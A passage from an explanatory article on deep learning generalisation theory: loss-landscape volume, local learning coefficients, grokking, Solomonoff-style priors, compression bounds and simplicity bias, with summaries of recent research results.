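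Preconditioning reduces the error by choosing long directions more often. It stretches the random directions along the axes where the region is long, shrinks them where it is short, and then corrects the average for the uneven choice. In the example, the ideal stretch turns the ellipsoid into a ball, so a single direction gives the exact volume. The right stretch for a real network is unknown, but the training algorithm Adam keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient, which is a rough guide to the curvature. Scherlis and Belrose got much larger estimates with these averages in a network with 4,810 weights. Surprisingly, the full matrix of curvatures hardly helped, and they don't know why.

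Larger estimates are better, because the method almost never overshoots by a significant amount. The chance that it exceeds the true volume by a factor of k is at most 1/k, so the chance of overestimating by 100 orders of magnitude is at most 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Even an error that large would be negligible, since estimates from single directions differ by thousands or millions of orders of magnitude. The estimate can therefore be treated as a lower bound on the volume of the region. It also leaves out equivalent networks elsewhere, such as copies with hidden units swapped, and nobody knows how far it falls below the true figure.

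### Overfitted networks and volume during training

Scherlis and Belrose "poisoned" an image network so that it would fit its training data but generalise badly. They trained the network, which had 3.4 million weights, on CIFAR10 and added a loss term that rewarded wrong answers on a separate set of images. The poisoned network still reached a low training loss, but its volume was smaller than a normal network's, with or without preconditioning. The difference appeared even when they compared predictions only on correctly labelled training images, where the two networks behaved alike.

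For much of training, the poisoned network had a larger volume than the normal network, apparently because the extra term slowed its learning. Its volume fell below the normal network's after about 30,000 steps, around the time their losses on new images diverged.

These results fit the volume hypothesis but don't establish it. The odds that training ends in one region rather than another are the ratio of their volumes multiplied by the ratio of how strongly training concentrates weights in each. Scherlis and Belrose measured only the volumes. They reject the strong claim that gradient descent samples from the Bayesian posterior, and expect only that volume matters more than concentration when comparing regions with low training loss.

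In Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights, the volume dropped quickly at the start of training and then declined smoothly. This is expected if description length measures what a network has learned. A network that predicts text well takes more bits to specify than an untrained one, which is a typical draw from the prior.

The researchers also varied the permitted divergence ε. The estimated volume shrank roughly like ε^(d/2), as in a bowl that curves upwards in all d directions, although the local learning coefficient λ of a trained network is usually far below d/2. They suggest that the divergence has fewer flat directions than the training loss, or that the Gaussian limits how far the flat directions extend. The method could also produce this exponent by itself. A random direction nearly always has some component along a curved axis, so r grows like √ε in almost every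 sampled direction, even if many axes are flat.

### The description length of Pythia 31M

Scherlis and Belrose estimate that a network drawn from the Gaussian used for the starting weights has a one in 10^(3.6 × 10⁸) chance of being within 0.01 nats of the trained Pythia 31M. Each factor of ten adds 3.32 bits to the description length, which comes to about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 bits per weight. Storing every weight as a 32-bit number takes only about 1 billion bits. Either the true volume is much larger than the estimate, or the Gaussian is an inefficient code for the trained weights.

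Pythia models train on about 300 billion tokens, so a description length of 1.2 billion bits is 0.004 bits per token. Suppose a Bayesian learner with Pythia's architecture and the Gaussian prior predicted all 300 billion tokens in turn. By Bushnaq's bound, its average loss would exceed that of the finished Pythia by at most 0.004 bits per token plus the tolerance ε. A tolerance of 0.01 nats is 0.014 bits, more than three times the description length per token, so a smaller tolerance gives a better bound. If the volume keeps shrinking like ε^(d/2), each tenfold cut in ε adds about 52 million bits to the description length. At a tolerance of 0.0001 nats, the learner's excess loss would then be at most about 0.0045 bits per token, compared with a total loss of several bits per token for a small language model.

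This figure is approximate. Bushnaq's proof requires agreement on every possible input, but Scherlis and Belrose averaged over 20 passages of text and compared the networks' predictions with each other, not with the words that came next. Underestimating the volume does no harm here, because a larger volume would make the bound tighter. But the bound applies to a Bayesian learner, and it doesn't explain how gradient descent found these weights or why any setting of them predicts text well.

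The description length per token is small mainly because Pythia 31M saw nearly 10,000 tokens for every weight, so even 39 bits per weight adds little per token. For the CIFAR10 network, the estimated description length is millions of bits, while encoding the labels of all 50,000 training images by guessing takes only 166,000 bits. The bound based on that estimate therefore doesn't guarantee that a Bayesian learner would beat guessing. The true description length may be much shorter, but these measurements don't yet give a useful guarantee for overparameterised networks, which pose the original puzzle.

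### Why more data leads to smaller volumes

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) found that networks trained on more data generalised better but occupied smaller volumes, so a larger volume does not always mean better generalisation. They trained networks on different fractions of a dataset, then measured the volume of the region around each network where the loss on the smallest fraction, which every network had seen, was below 0.1. On handwritten digits and CIFAR10, the networks trained on only that fraction had the largest volumes and by far the worst test accuracy.

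They also measured each network on its own training set. The largest distance to the edge of the region in any of 500 random directions fell as a power of the number of training examples across three orders of magnitude.

| Images and network | Exponent of the distance | Test accuracy, 0.1% of the data | Test accuracy, all the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | −0.18 | 67.5% | 97.7% |
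| MNIST, convolutional | −0.09 | 70.5% | 99.1% |
| CIFAR10, fully connected | −0.34 | 19.7% | 52.8% |
| CIFAR10, convolutional | −0.23 | 23.0% | 75.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST, fully connected | −0.37 | 63.9% | 88.2% |

With the first exponent, a thousand times as much data reduces the distance to 28% of its original value. That network has about 235,000 weights, so its volume falls by about 129,000 orders of magnitude. The exponents depend on the method. For the same network, lowering the loss limit from 0.1 to 0.01 changes the exponent from −0.18 to −0.26. In both datasets with two networks in the table, the convolutional network has the smaller exponent and the better accuracy.

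Mislabelled data reduced the volume more than the same amount of correct data did. Fan and colleagues started with 6,000 digits or 5,000 CIFAR10 images and added images with wrong labels. Adding as few as 3% usually made the volume noticeably smaller, though not in a few CIFAR10 runs. So in the loss landscape of a small training set, many small regions contain networks that generalise very badly, a few contain networks that generalise very well, and the largest regions contain mediocre ones.

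A Bayesian learner behaves in the same way. Suppose the correct function has volume 2⁻⁴⁰, and a simpler function, wrong on a tenth of all inputs, has volume 2⁻²⁰. The simpler function has a 35% chance of fitting ten random examples. If it does, the learner still gives it about a million times the probability of the correct one. Its chance of fitting 100 examples is only 0.003%. Once the data rule it out, the correct function can have the largest volume among those that remain, although its own volume has not changed. Volume therefore indicates which solution a learner should expect given the data it has, but a solution with less volume may be the correct one, and only more data can reveal that.

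In comparisons on a fixed training set, larger volumes accompanied higher test accuracy, which is the more familiar pattern. When Fan and colleagues trained networks on the same digits, using smaller batches increased both. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a version of gradient descent designed to find flat regions, also increased both, though the gain in accuracy was modest.

The results for images did not hold for every task. For modular arithmetic, and for separating points on two-dimensional spirals, networks trained on larger datasets sometimes had more volume than the networks that training found. The differences on these tasks were comparable to the variation between random starts. Fan and colleagues point out that many small regions with similar test accuracy can together hold more volume than one large region, and their method cannot detect this. They also measure geometric volume,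 scaling each direction to the size of the trained weights, so their volumes are not prior probabilities and cannot be used directly in Bayesian formulas.

### Estimating the local learning coefficient

Volume at one tolerance is a single number, while λ describes how fast the volume shrinks as the tolerance falls. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, estimate λ around a trained network without measuring any volume. If the volume with excess loss below t grows like t^λ, the share with excess loss close to t is proportional to t^(λ−1). Now let the weights wander at random, so that the chance of being at a setting is proportional to e^(−nβt), where n is the number of training examples and β controls how far the weights wander. The average excess loss is then λ/(nβ), apart from the effect of logarithmic factors. Rearranging gives the estimate:

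λ ≈ nβ × (average loss while wandering − loss of the trained network).

Lau and colleagues set β to 1/log n. With 50,000 examples, nβ is about 4,600, so if the random walk raises the loss by 0.1, λ is about 460. Each step of the walk follows the gradient on a small batch, adds Gaussian noise, and pulls the weights slightly back towards the trained network. Without that pull, the walk could drift into a region with a different λ.

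Researchers have to choose the step size, the strength of the pull, the temperature and the length of the walk. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025), a study of small transformers, tried a grid of settings and settled on eight walks of 4,000 steps, discarding the first 2,500 steps of each. When a network's λ is unknown, a stable estimate is not proof that the estimate is correct.

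The main check uses networks without nonlinear units, for which mathematicians know λ exactly. The estimates matched the theory in networks of up to 100 million weights. For a small ReLU network, *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) reports that the fast walk agrees with a slower, more careful sampler. This agreement supports the sampling but does not test the formula, which both samplers use.

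Estimates of λ can be too low even for simple models. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) estimated λ for polynomials of degree up to about 1,000, fitted to 500 points. Different coefficients always give a different polynomial, so λ should be half the number of coefficients, but the estimates were lower. The paper suggests that restricting the inputs to a short interval makes the model singular. This can't be right, because two different polynomials never agree on a whole interval. A better explanation is that some coefficients barely affect the output. If the inputs lie between −0.5 and 0.5, changing the coefficient of x¹⁰⁰ by 1 changes the output by less than 10⁻³⁰. When there are more coefficients than data points, changing the coefficients in some directions also leaves the training loss exactly constant.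 The walk measures how flat the loss appears at a finite tolerance, not the limit in Watanabe's theorems. As Vaintrob's examples suggested, this effective value may be more relevant for realistic amounts of data.

### How far the estimate predicts test error

Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image network, on CIFAR10 with different learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of momentum (a setting that carries part of each step over into the next). Most runs reached a training loss near zero, so training loss did not distinguish good networks from bad ones. The estimated λ was more informative, because higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all gave a lower estimate and a higher test accuracy. However, nobody knows the true λ of these networks, and Lau and colleagues recommend comparing estimates only between models in a shared context, such as models whose training differs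 in one setting.

Comparing λ across architectures can mislead about which model generalises better. In a footnote, Lakkapragada mentions fitting a wave with a wide ReLU network, which memorised the data, and with a linear model made of sine waves, which generalised. The ReLU network had the lower λ.

A low λ also does not show that a network has learned the rule its designers intended. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) trained transformers to judge whether brackets nest correctly. They left out every sequence with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order, so a network could label all the training data correctly by counting. Counting gives the wrong answer on the excluded sequences, where accuracy averaged 31% across 100 networks.

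Wang and Murfet then added sequences that both rules classify in the same way. Adding sequences that were almost correctly nested raised λ for the networks that checked nesting but hardly changed it for those that counted. All 100 networks trained on the new data learned to count, and the average accuracy fell to 0.4%. They also tried adding sequences with almost equal numbers of brackets. They expected this to raise λ for counting, but it lowered λ for both rules, and more for nesting. The average accuracy rose to 49.7%. In both cases, the change in λ correctly predicted which rule would become more common. Which rule has the lower λ depends on the training data, but neither λ nor the training data determines which rule is correct on the sequences left out of training.

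### A guarantee near the best weights

Watanabe's theorems link λ to the error of a Bayesian learner. For networks trained by minimising the loss, the evidence about the local coefficient was empirical until Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, proved a guarantee. It covers all weights within a small distance δ of a setting with the lowest possible expected loss. With high probability over the choice of n training examples, they all satisfy

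expected loss ≤ training loss + 96√(2λLB/n) + Cδ² + η.

Here λ is the local coefficient at the best setting, B is the largest loss near it, and L and C are constants that depend on the model. The margin η can be any positive number, but a smaller η makes the guarantee less certain.

The proof first shows that the expected loss curves upwards in at most 2λ directions. Close to the best setting of the weights, only these directions change the loss on individual examples much, so the number of noticeably different networks there depends on the number of curved directions, not the total number of weights. When a region contains few different networks, the training loss there is unlikely to differ much from the expected loss. The proof would also work with the number of curved directions in place of 2λ, and would give a tighter bound. It therefore supports λ as a measure of complexity but does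 not show that λ predicts error better than curvature does.

The bound is also much too loose for practical use. With 50,000 examples and L and B both equal to 1, the term with λ exceeds the largest possible loss once λ is above 2.7. The theorem assumes that some setting of the weights predicts as well as any function could, that training ends close to such a setting, and that the loss is analytic, which excludes ReLUs. In experiments with ReLU networks, Muta and Imaizumi found no clear support for the limit on curved directions.

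One of their examples shows that λ is a property of the weights, not of the function. They write a table with ten rows and three columns as a product of two matrices. Two settings of the matrices give exactly the correct table, but λ is 7 at one and 10.5 at the other. A Bayesian learner with enough data would favour the first, although both make the same predictions.

### Grokking

Sometimes a network fits its training data early, does badly on new data for a long time, and then abruptly gets better on new data while its training accuracy stays at 100%. Researchers call this grokking. The usual example is modular addition, where the network learns from some of the possible sums and has to work out the rest. Because the training accuracy doesn't change, researchers can use grokking to test whether volume can distinguish memorising from generalising.

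Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, trained a network with 1,024 hidden units on addition modulo 53, from 100 random starts. Their estimate of λ, which used only the training data, rose to a peak before the network generalised, then fell as accuracy on new sums improved. The total curvature of the loss at first rose and fell with λ, but after the network had generalised it began to rise again while λ continued to fall, so the two measures are not interchangeable.

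Cullen and colleagues' theoretical explanation is weaker than their experiment. They derived formulas for λ in this type of network and describe grokking as a move from a memorising region with a high λ to a generalising region with a low one. But for the network in the experiment, the formulas give a λ between about 2,800 and 27,100 for memorising, and about 80,900 for a typical generalising solution that uses all 1,024 hidden units. The generalising solution's λ falls below the top of the memorising range only if the solution effectively uses at most 343 units, and below the bottom only if it uses at most 35. Yet in the experiments, the final λ grew in proportion to the number of hidden units, which Cullen and colleagues interpret as a sign that wider networks use their extra units. The memorising formula also treats the first layer as frozen, so the memorising and generalising values describe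 different models.

Fan and colleagues measured volume directly during grokking, in networks that learned arithmetic modulo 97. Between 500 and 5,000 passes through the data, the volume shrank steadily while test accuracy rose sharply and the training loss hardly changed. This can be consistent with the falling λ, because λ is an exponent. A region with a lower λ has the larger volume when the tolerance ε is small enough, but it can have the smaller volume at a larger ε. Suppose the volume is ε⁵⁰ around a memorising solution and 10⁻¹⁰⁰ × ε¹⁰ around a generalising one. The memorising region is then larger at ε = 0.01 (10⁻¹⁰⁰ against 10⁻¹²⁰) and smaller at ε = 0.0001 (10⁻²⁰⁰ against 10⁻¹⁴⁰). Fan and colleagues used a single tolerance for each comparison and counted only weights they could reach in a straight line. The two studies also used different networks, so this explanation is possible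 but untested.

Neither measure is a good predictor of when a network will generalise. Lakkapragada trained 500 networks on addition modulo 53, and 168 of them grokked. Lakkapragada used them to test an idea from chemistry, that the time a network takes to generalise depends exponentially on the change in free energy. The relationship had the expected direction but was weak. In a second experiment, on small networks that change in several sudden steps, even the direction depended on how Lakkapragada identified the steps.

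## Why real data might suit the prior that networks carry

To explain why networks succeed, we need claims about both the world and the functions that networks favour. One proposal derives both claims by comparing networks with an ideal learner that considers every possible computer program.

### Prediction by weighting all programs

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described a general method of prediction, now called Solomonoff induction. The learner treats every program as a hypothesis about the data, gives short programs more prior probability than long ones, and updates these probabilities as data arrive. It predicts by averaging the programs' predictions, weighted by their current probabilities. No computer can do this exactly, because there are infinitely many programs and no general way to tell which will finish.

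Bushnaq uses a version in which the preference for short programs doesn't have to be assumed separately. Suppose a machine accepts only programs of exactly 100 bits, all equally probable. If a function needs only 20 bits, the machine never reads the other 80, so they can take any values. At least 2⁸⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰ programs therefore compute that function, and their combined prior probability is at least 2⁻²⁰. For a function that needs 30 bits, the same argument gives a lower bound of 2⁻³⁰, about a thousandth as large. The unread bits have the same effect as redundant weights in a network.

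The proof of Bushnaq's bound for networks also works with programs in place of weights. If a program of 1,000 bits generates the labels, the learner's total loss exceeds that program's by at most 1,000 bits, whatever the order or source of the inputs. Over a million labels, that is a thousandth of a bit per label. Changing the programming language adds to the bound at most the length of a translator between the two languages, which doesn't grow with the data.

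Bushnaq limits the programs' running time and memory to make the method computable. The guarantee then compares the learner with any program that runs within those limits, and the bound on the learner's error grows with that program's errors as well as its length. The learner does well only if some short program predicts the data efficiently. Bushnaq thinks no such program exists for some problems, and says he doesn't know why one exists for so many practical ones.

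### Whether networks can stand in for programs

Bushnaq proposes that a network with a uniform or Gaussian prior roughly imitates this limited learner. He splits the idea into two conjectures, one about the network imitating the learner and one about the learner imitating the network.

The first is that a learner using programs does almost as well as one using networks. The program learner's total loss should exceed the bound for the network learner by at most the number of bits needed to describe the architecture as a program. Bushnaq expects something like this to be true, because a program with enough time and memory can simulate any network to any chosen precision.

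The second conjecture, the one that matters for the prior, is that a learner using networks has a total loss no greater than the sum of any efficient program's total loss, the program's length, and a fixed amount for building a general-purpose computer out of weights. If this held, replacing programs with networks would be little worse than changing the programming language. The usual prior over weights would then be a good starting guess in any world that short, efficient programs predict well.

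Bushnaq thinks the second conjecture is probably false for arbitrary architectures. His definition of a network covers any family of functions with adjustable parameters, including polynomials, and a polynomial cannot run programs. Transformers can simulate a computer with limited memory if they write out intermediate steps and read them back. He first thought this ability would be enough for the conjecture to hold, but he couldn't complete the proof.

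Unused weights cause the difficulty. A 20-bit program leaves the other 80 bits free, whereas a transformer has to stop its spare parts from interfering. Suppose each hidden unit stores one bit of the program. A strongly negative bias keeps a spare unit switched off, and its other weights can then vary a great deal, but large incoming weights would overcome the bias and switch the unit on. In Bushnaq's attempts, this restriction multiplied the program's length by a factor above one. If the factor were two, a 1,000-bit program would hold 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰ of the prior instead of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The number of extra bits would grow with the program, whereas changing languages adds at most a fixed number.

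The closest proved result is for priors designed for the purpose. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, show how to turn any program into the weights of a transformer that runs it within given limits on time and memory. Learned vectors placed before the input hold the program, and the other weights act as its interpreter. One of their priors gives the weights that encode a program of length K a probability of 2^(−K), and gives every other setting of the weights a probability of zero. As the limits increase, the smallest total of program length and data loss under this prior comes within a constant of the smallest that any computable code could achieve.

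That settles whether a suitable prior over a transformer's weights exists, but not whether an ordinary Gaussian is one. Shaw and colleagues also built a smoother prior from an adaptive mixture of Gaussians, so that gradient-based methods could work with it. On an algorithmic task, the resulting objective favoured a simple, hand-built solution that generalised well, but standard training from random weights did not find that solution.

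### Circuits, search and very wide networks

Kaarel Hänni, who debated the proposal with Bushnaq and Vaintrob in *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, thinks that networks should be compared with a learner that prefers small circuits rather than short programs. A network is more like a circuit, which uses each component once, and a short program that runs for a long time may need an enormous circuit. The argument is incomplete because nobody has shown that simple functions dominate when we draw circuits of a given size uniformly, as they do when we draw programs, or that random weights resemble random circuits.

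He also suspects that many combinations of architecture and prior generalise badly, so an argument for good generalisation that applied to all of them would be wrong about many. His example is an infinitely wide network learning functions of binary inputs. By his calculation, which he calls rough, it fits the data with a weighted sum of fixed patterns and can't construct useful intermediate quantities. Mingard and colleagues calculated a low error for very wide networks on handwritten digits, which is evidence against his view on easy tasks but doesn't settle what happens on tasks that need several intermediate steps.

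Hänni's other objection is that a simple solution can be hard to reach through small changes. The idea of a wheel is simple, yet evolution, which proceeds by small changes, has rarely produced one. Bushnaq answered that a learner moving in small steps can still acquire rules about what to try next, and that these rules eventually take it far from where it started. Vaintrob, who raised the parity objection discussed earlier, expects trained networks to find solutions with more separate parts than the most compact solution has. Networks that learn group operations, a family that includes modular addition, seem to add up many small circuits, each only slightly better than chance. Hänni points out that this sum partly resembles Solomonoff's average over programs, although neither the circuits nor the way training selects them matches Solomonoff's prior.

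### The argument from physics

Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, look to the laws of physics for a reason why real data might suit the prior that networks carry. A greyscale photograph with a million pixels, each with 256 possible values, is one of 256^1,000,000 possible images. An arbitrary rule for telling cats from dogs would need a separate probability for each image, but networks with a few million weights can tell the animals apart. Lin and colleagues argue that the rules people care about belong to a tiny class that small networks can compute.

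They illustrate this with a microphone that records air pressure at 1,000 moments. Physicists often find that minus the logarithm of a probability is a polynomial of low degree, between 2 and 4. If the degree is 2, the polynomial has 501,501 coefficients. If each reading directly affects only its neighbours in time, about 2,000 remain. If the law is also the same at every moment, three are enough. Networks can compute such polynomials with few hidden units, because four are enough to multiply two numbers to any desired accuracy.

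Depth helps when the process that produces the data has several stages. For example, a picture of a cat depends first on the animal's shape, then on its posture, then on the lighting, and a network can undo these stages one layer at a time. Lin and colleagues proved that a network with a single hidden layer needs 2ⁿ units to multiply n numbers, or about a million for 20 numbers. A deep network can multiply the 20 numbers in pairs, which takes 19 multiplications and fewer than a hundred units, not counting those that copy numbers forward.

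Lin and colleagues acknowledge limits to the argument. If we discard some of the variables in a simple process, or observe them only after an arbitrary transformation, the distribution of what we observe can be very complicated. They also point out that the standard model of particle physics has only 32 parameters, but those parameters do not give us a practical way to label a photograph. A simulation that started from them would be a short program, but it would take impossibly long to run, so Bushnaq's limited learner would have to exclude it.

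Lin and colleagues also consider only how many weights a function needs and don't measure its volume. Nagayasu and Watanabe's limit connects the number of weights to λ, but a low λ does not ensure a large share of the prior.

### How far real datasets compress

If real data have simple structure, a compression program should be able to find some of it. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) used bzip2, a standard tool, to compress a collection of Amazon reviews to 393.2 megabytes. When they shuffled the data at random first, the compressed size was 836.7 megabytes, so the order of the text accounts for a saving of 53%. For LibriSpeech, a collection of recorded speech, the sizes were 8.36 gigabytes in the original order and 9.69 gigabytes shuffled, a saving of 14%. These sizes include the decompression program and are upper limits, since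 a better compressor might find more structure.

A classifier needs structure in the labels, and images can be compressible even when their labels are random. Goldblum and colleagues therefore compressed the labels too, assuming that the recipient already has the images. The sender transmits a trained network and the information needed to correct its predictions. To send the network in fewer bits, they trained it only along 2,000 to 5,000 random directions in weight space and rounded the coordinates. The total for CIFAR10 was far below the 166,000 bits that guessing requires, even including 2.5 kilobytes (20,000 bits) of computer code.

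They also arranged data from spreadsheets, such as records of airline delays, as images and gave them to a convolutional network. The network generalised well even though neighbouring pixels were unrelated. This suggests that different kinds of datasets share some structure that suits networks. However, Teney and colleagues found that decision trees often do better than standard networks on spreadsheet data.

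Goldblum and colleagues then tested whether language models prefer simple sequences, using number sequences generated by short arithmetic rules. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 when i counts up from zero. The probability GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of the shortest rule that generates it, and larger versions of GPT-3 assigned simple sequences more probability than smaller versions did. But GPT-3 had already been trained on a vast amount of text, so its preference could come from that data instead of the prior.

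A test on GPT-2, an earlier model, separates the two. The researchers had trained and untrained versions generate sequences of 100 binary symbols, then estimated the average complexity of the sequences.

| Source of the sequences | Average complexity |
|---|---|
| Fair coin tosses | 98.36 |
| Untrained GPT-2, three sizes | 97.99 to 98.00 |
| Trained GPT-2, smallest | 60.81 |
| Trained GPT-2, middle size | 48.41 |
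| Trained GPT-2, largest | 46.34 |

With 100,000 sequences from each source, the difference between the untrained networks and coin tosses is far too large to be due to chance, but it is less than half a percent. Almost all of the preference for simple sequences appeared during training. The test may understate the simplicity of the untrained networks, because a network that gives both symbols a probability near 50% computes a very simple function and still produces sequences that look random. Even so, the test offers little support for the claim that a transformer's starting weights already favour the patterns found in text.

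### Error bounds from compressed models

Compression can also guarantee that a particular trained network will predict well. Choose a code for networks before seeing the data, and suppose that the trained network takes C bits in that code. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of n independent training examples,

expected error ≤ training error + √((C ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).

The number of weights does not appear in the formula. Few networks have short codes, so it is unlikely that any of them fits the training data well by luck. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, cites a bound of 16.6%, holding with 95% probability, on the CIFAR10 error of a network with millions of weights. By the simple formula above, a network with no training errors would need a code shorter than 4,000 bits to reach that figure. Goldblum and colleagues point out that researchers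 often tune the code, or the equivalent prior, on part of the training set. Such a bound is still valid for the remaining data, but it is weaker evidence about the prior that the network started with.

For language models, the formula needs changes because the words in a text are not independent and the loss has no upper limit. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, proved a version that handles both problems. They evaluated it on Pythia models with between 70 million and several billion weights, at the point in training where each had seen about 20 tokens per weight, and rounded every weight to 4 bits. They also give a typical example with 3 bits per weight and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens:

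| Contribution to the bound | Nats per token |
|---|---|
| Size of the compressed model | 1.22 |
| Protection against extremely low probabilities | 0.47 |
| Accuracy lost by rounding the weights | 0.10 |
| Variation in the loss from token to token | 0.03 |
| Total | about 1.8 |

The training loss is about 2 nats per token, so the loss on new text is guaranteed to be at most about 3.8, compared with 11 for guessing. A loss of 3.8 means the model typically gives the correct token a probability of 2%, and a loss of 2 means about 14%. The guarantee therefore rules out most of the ways the model could fail, though the actual gap between the loss on training text and on new text is far smaller than the 1.8 that the guarantee allows.

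The guarantee covers only how well the model would predict a freshly drawn next token when the preceding text comes from the training set. New documents would be a harder test, and language models have hundreds of times more weights than training documents. To get a useful bound for whole documents, researchers had to compress the models so much that their performance dropped sharply. These models also have 20 tokens per weight, so they are not overparameterised in the sense that made Zhang and colleagues' image classifiers puzzling.

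We can learn little about the Gaussian prior from the bound, because Finzi and colleagues chose a different code. They stored each weight in 4 bits, which raised the loss by a fraction of a nat per token. Scherlis and Belrose used the Gaussian and estimated 39 bits per weight for Pythia 31M at a divergence of 0.01 nats. If their scaling rule holds, allowing 0.1 nats would lower this only to about 37. Some of the difference may come from their method, which underestimates volume, but a compression bound can evidently be good without the Gaussian being a good code.

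Finzi and colleagues also estimated how much information a model absorbs, without compressing its weights. Their estimate is based on a hypothetical sender and receiver who start with identical untrained networks. The sender transmits each token using the current network's predictions, and both then train on that token. At the end, the receiver has the text and the trained network. The total number of bits sent, minus the number needed to send the same text using the trained network's predictions, is an estimate of the information in the network.

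For the Pythia models, this estimate grew roughly as the square root of the number of weights. The fitted curve gives about 19 bits per weight at a billion weights, which is much worse than rounding, and extrapolates to about 2 at 100 billion. If the trend continues, larger models trained on proportionally more text should have a smaller gap between training loss and loss on new text. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that they infer the low complexity from the training curve and don't explain why the curve has that shape.

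### Wilson's case against a special mystery

Wilson argues that researchers have overstated the puzzle. A polynomial of degree 150 can also fit both structured data and pure noise, and it will predict the structured data sensibly if the loss penalises high powers more than low ones. If the penalty doubles with each power, for instance, the corresponding Gaussian prior gives the coefficient of x¹⁰ a standard deviation 1/32 as large as the constant term's. The polynomial can still take almost any shape, but it uses high powers only where the data require them.

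With a suitable prior of this kind, even Skalse's polynomial of degree 500,000 could predict well. Wilson also discusses a well-known textbook example in which Bayesian model comparison appeared to favour polynomials of moderate degree. He attributes that result to a poor prior, which gave every coefficient the same Gaussian. In his view, a large model generalises if it prefers simple solutions without ruling out complex ones, and older bounds like the one above already cover this case. They also cover "double descent", in which the error on new data falls, rises and then falls again as a model grows.

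This is a good answer to the first of the two questions that Murfet distinguished, how a model with too many parameters can generalise at all. The polynomial makes the second question harder, because a person had to give its coefficients unequal priors, whereas a network does well with much the same Gaussian in every layer. Wilson suggests that adding weights increases the volume of simple solutions, but he calls the reason why larger models have a stronger bias towards simplicity "a fascinating open question". He cites Chiang and colleagues' Guess and Check results as evidence that gradient descent is not essential, but later experiments by Peleg and Hein weaken that evidence.

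Wilson also lists ways in which networks do differ from most other models, such as learning which inputs count as similar. Two photographs of faces turned at the same angle can differ in almost every pixel, but a network trained to estimate the angle learns to represent them similarly. He writes that it is not entirely clear why networks are so efficient at this.

### Tasks on which a preference for simplicity hurts

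The match between networks and data is imperfect even on artificial tasks with very short descriptions. When numbers are added modulo 27, raising one of them by 1 can change the answer from 26 to 0, and such jumps recur throughout the table of sums. Teney and colleagues optimised an activation function for this task and obtained a wave-like curve. Networks with this curve learned about ten times faster than ReLU networks, and the long delay of grokking almost disappeared. A single curve optimised for 22 algorithmic tasks together gave an average accuracy of 61.5% on them, compared with 19.9% for ReLUs. The curves had an advantage because they were fitted to these tasks, but the results still show that ReLUs suit the tasks badly.

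A simple but wrong rule can also fit the training data. Teney and colleagues made collages that joined a handwritten digit to a CIFAR10 picture, and in the training set both halves indicated the correct label. They then tested the networks on collages in which only the picture indicated the label. ReLU networks scored 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes, because they had relied entirely on the digit. Networks with an activation function optimised for the pictures used the pictures more, but after enough training they also came to rely mainly on the digits.

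This is not a failure under any theorem about new data from the same source, because the digit predicts the label perfectly in further training collages. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025), which measures simplicity by how rapidly a function's output changes, reports that the effect of the preference for simplicity differs even among ordinary image tasks.

### Whether "the world is simple" is an explanation

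The claim that networks succeed because the world is simple is circular if "simple" just means "easy for networks to learn". We can avoid the circularity by measuring simplicity without training a network, for example by file size, the length of an arithmetic rule or the number of constants in a physical law. But these measures don't closely match how easily networks learn a task. Addition modulo 27 takes one line of code, and nobody knows a short rule for recognising a cat, yet ReLU networks are far better suited to recognising cats.

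Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data, counts too much data as simple for this purpose. If we encrypt a long, repetitive file with a short key, a short program can still reproduce the result from the original pattern, the key and the encryption method, but compression tools and networks can't detect the pattern. The measure also depends on the programming language, and its values for two languages can differ by up to the length of a program that translates between them. That difference is negligible for an unlimited stream of data, but a translator of 20,000 bits is significant next to the 166,000 bits of CIFAR10's labels.

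A general measure of simplicity also doesn't explain why one architecture performs better than another. If a short program rearranged the pixels of every photograph in the same scrambled order, the complexity of the task would hardly change. A fully connected network with independent Gaussian weights would have exactly the same prior as before, apart from the new pixel order, but a convolutional network would lose the benefit of having neighbouring pixels next to each other. In the University of Oxford's *Deep neural networks and Occam's razor*, the physicist Ard Louis, who worked on the experiments on random networks, agrees that simplicity is too broad to explain such differences. He suggests looking at symmetries that networks share with their data.

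People also choose the architectures and the tasks, which might make the match look better than it is. Goldblum and colleagues calculated how much the choice of architecture could mislead us. If someone picks the best of 100 million models using 20,000 test images, its accuracy on those images will, with 99% probability, be within 3.4 percentage points of its true accuracy. The gap is small because picking one model out of 100 million takes only 27 bits of information. With random labels, even the best model would therefore score close to chance, so trial and error alone can't explain the success of image classifiers. The choice of tasks is harder to correct for, because researchers publish and reuse datasets on which some method works.

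Louis infers from the success of networks in science that their bias "must mirror something deep about the structure of the natural world". To test this, we would need to measure the structure of a dataset first and then predict which networks will learn it. Mingard and colleagues came close for functions of seven inputs, but their calculation required knowing the correct function. Predicting before training whether an architecture suits a dataset is still an open problem, according to Teney and colleagues.
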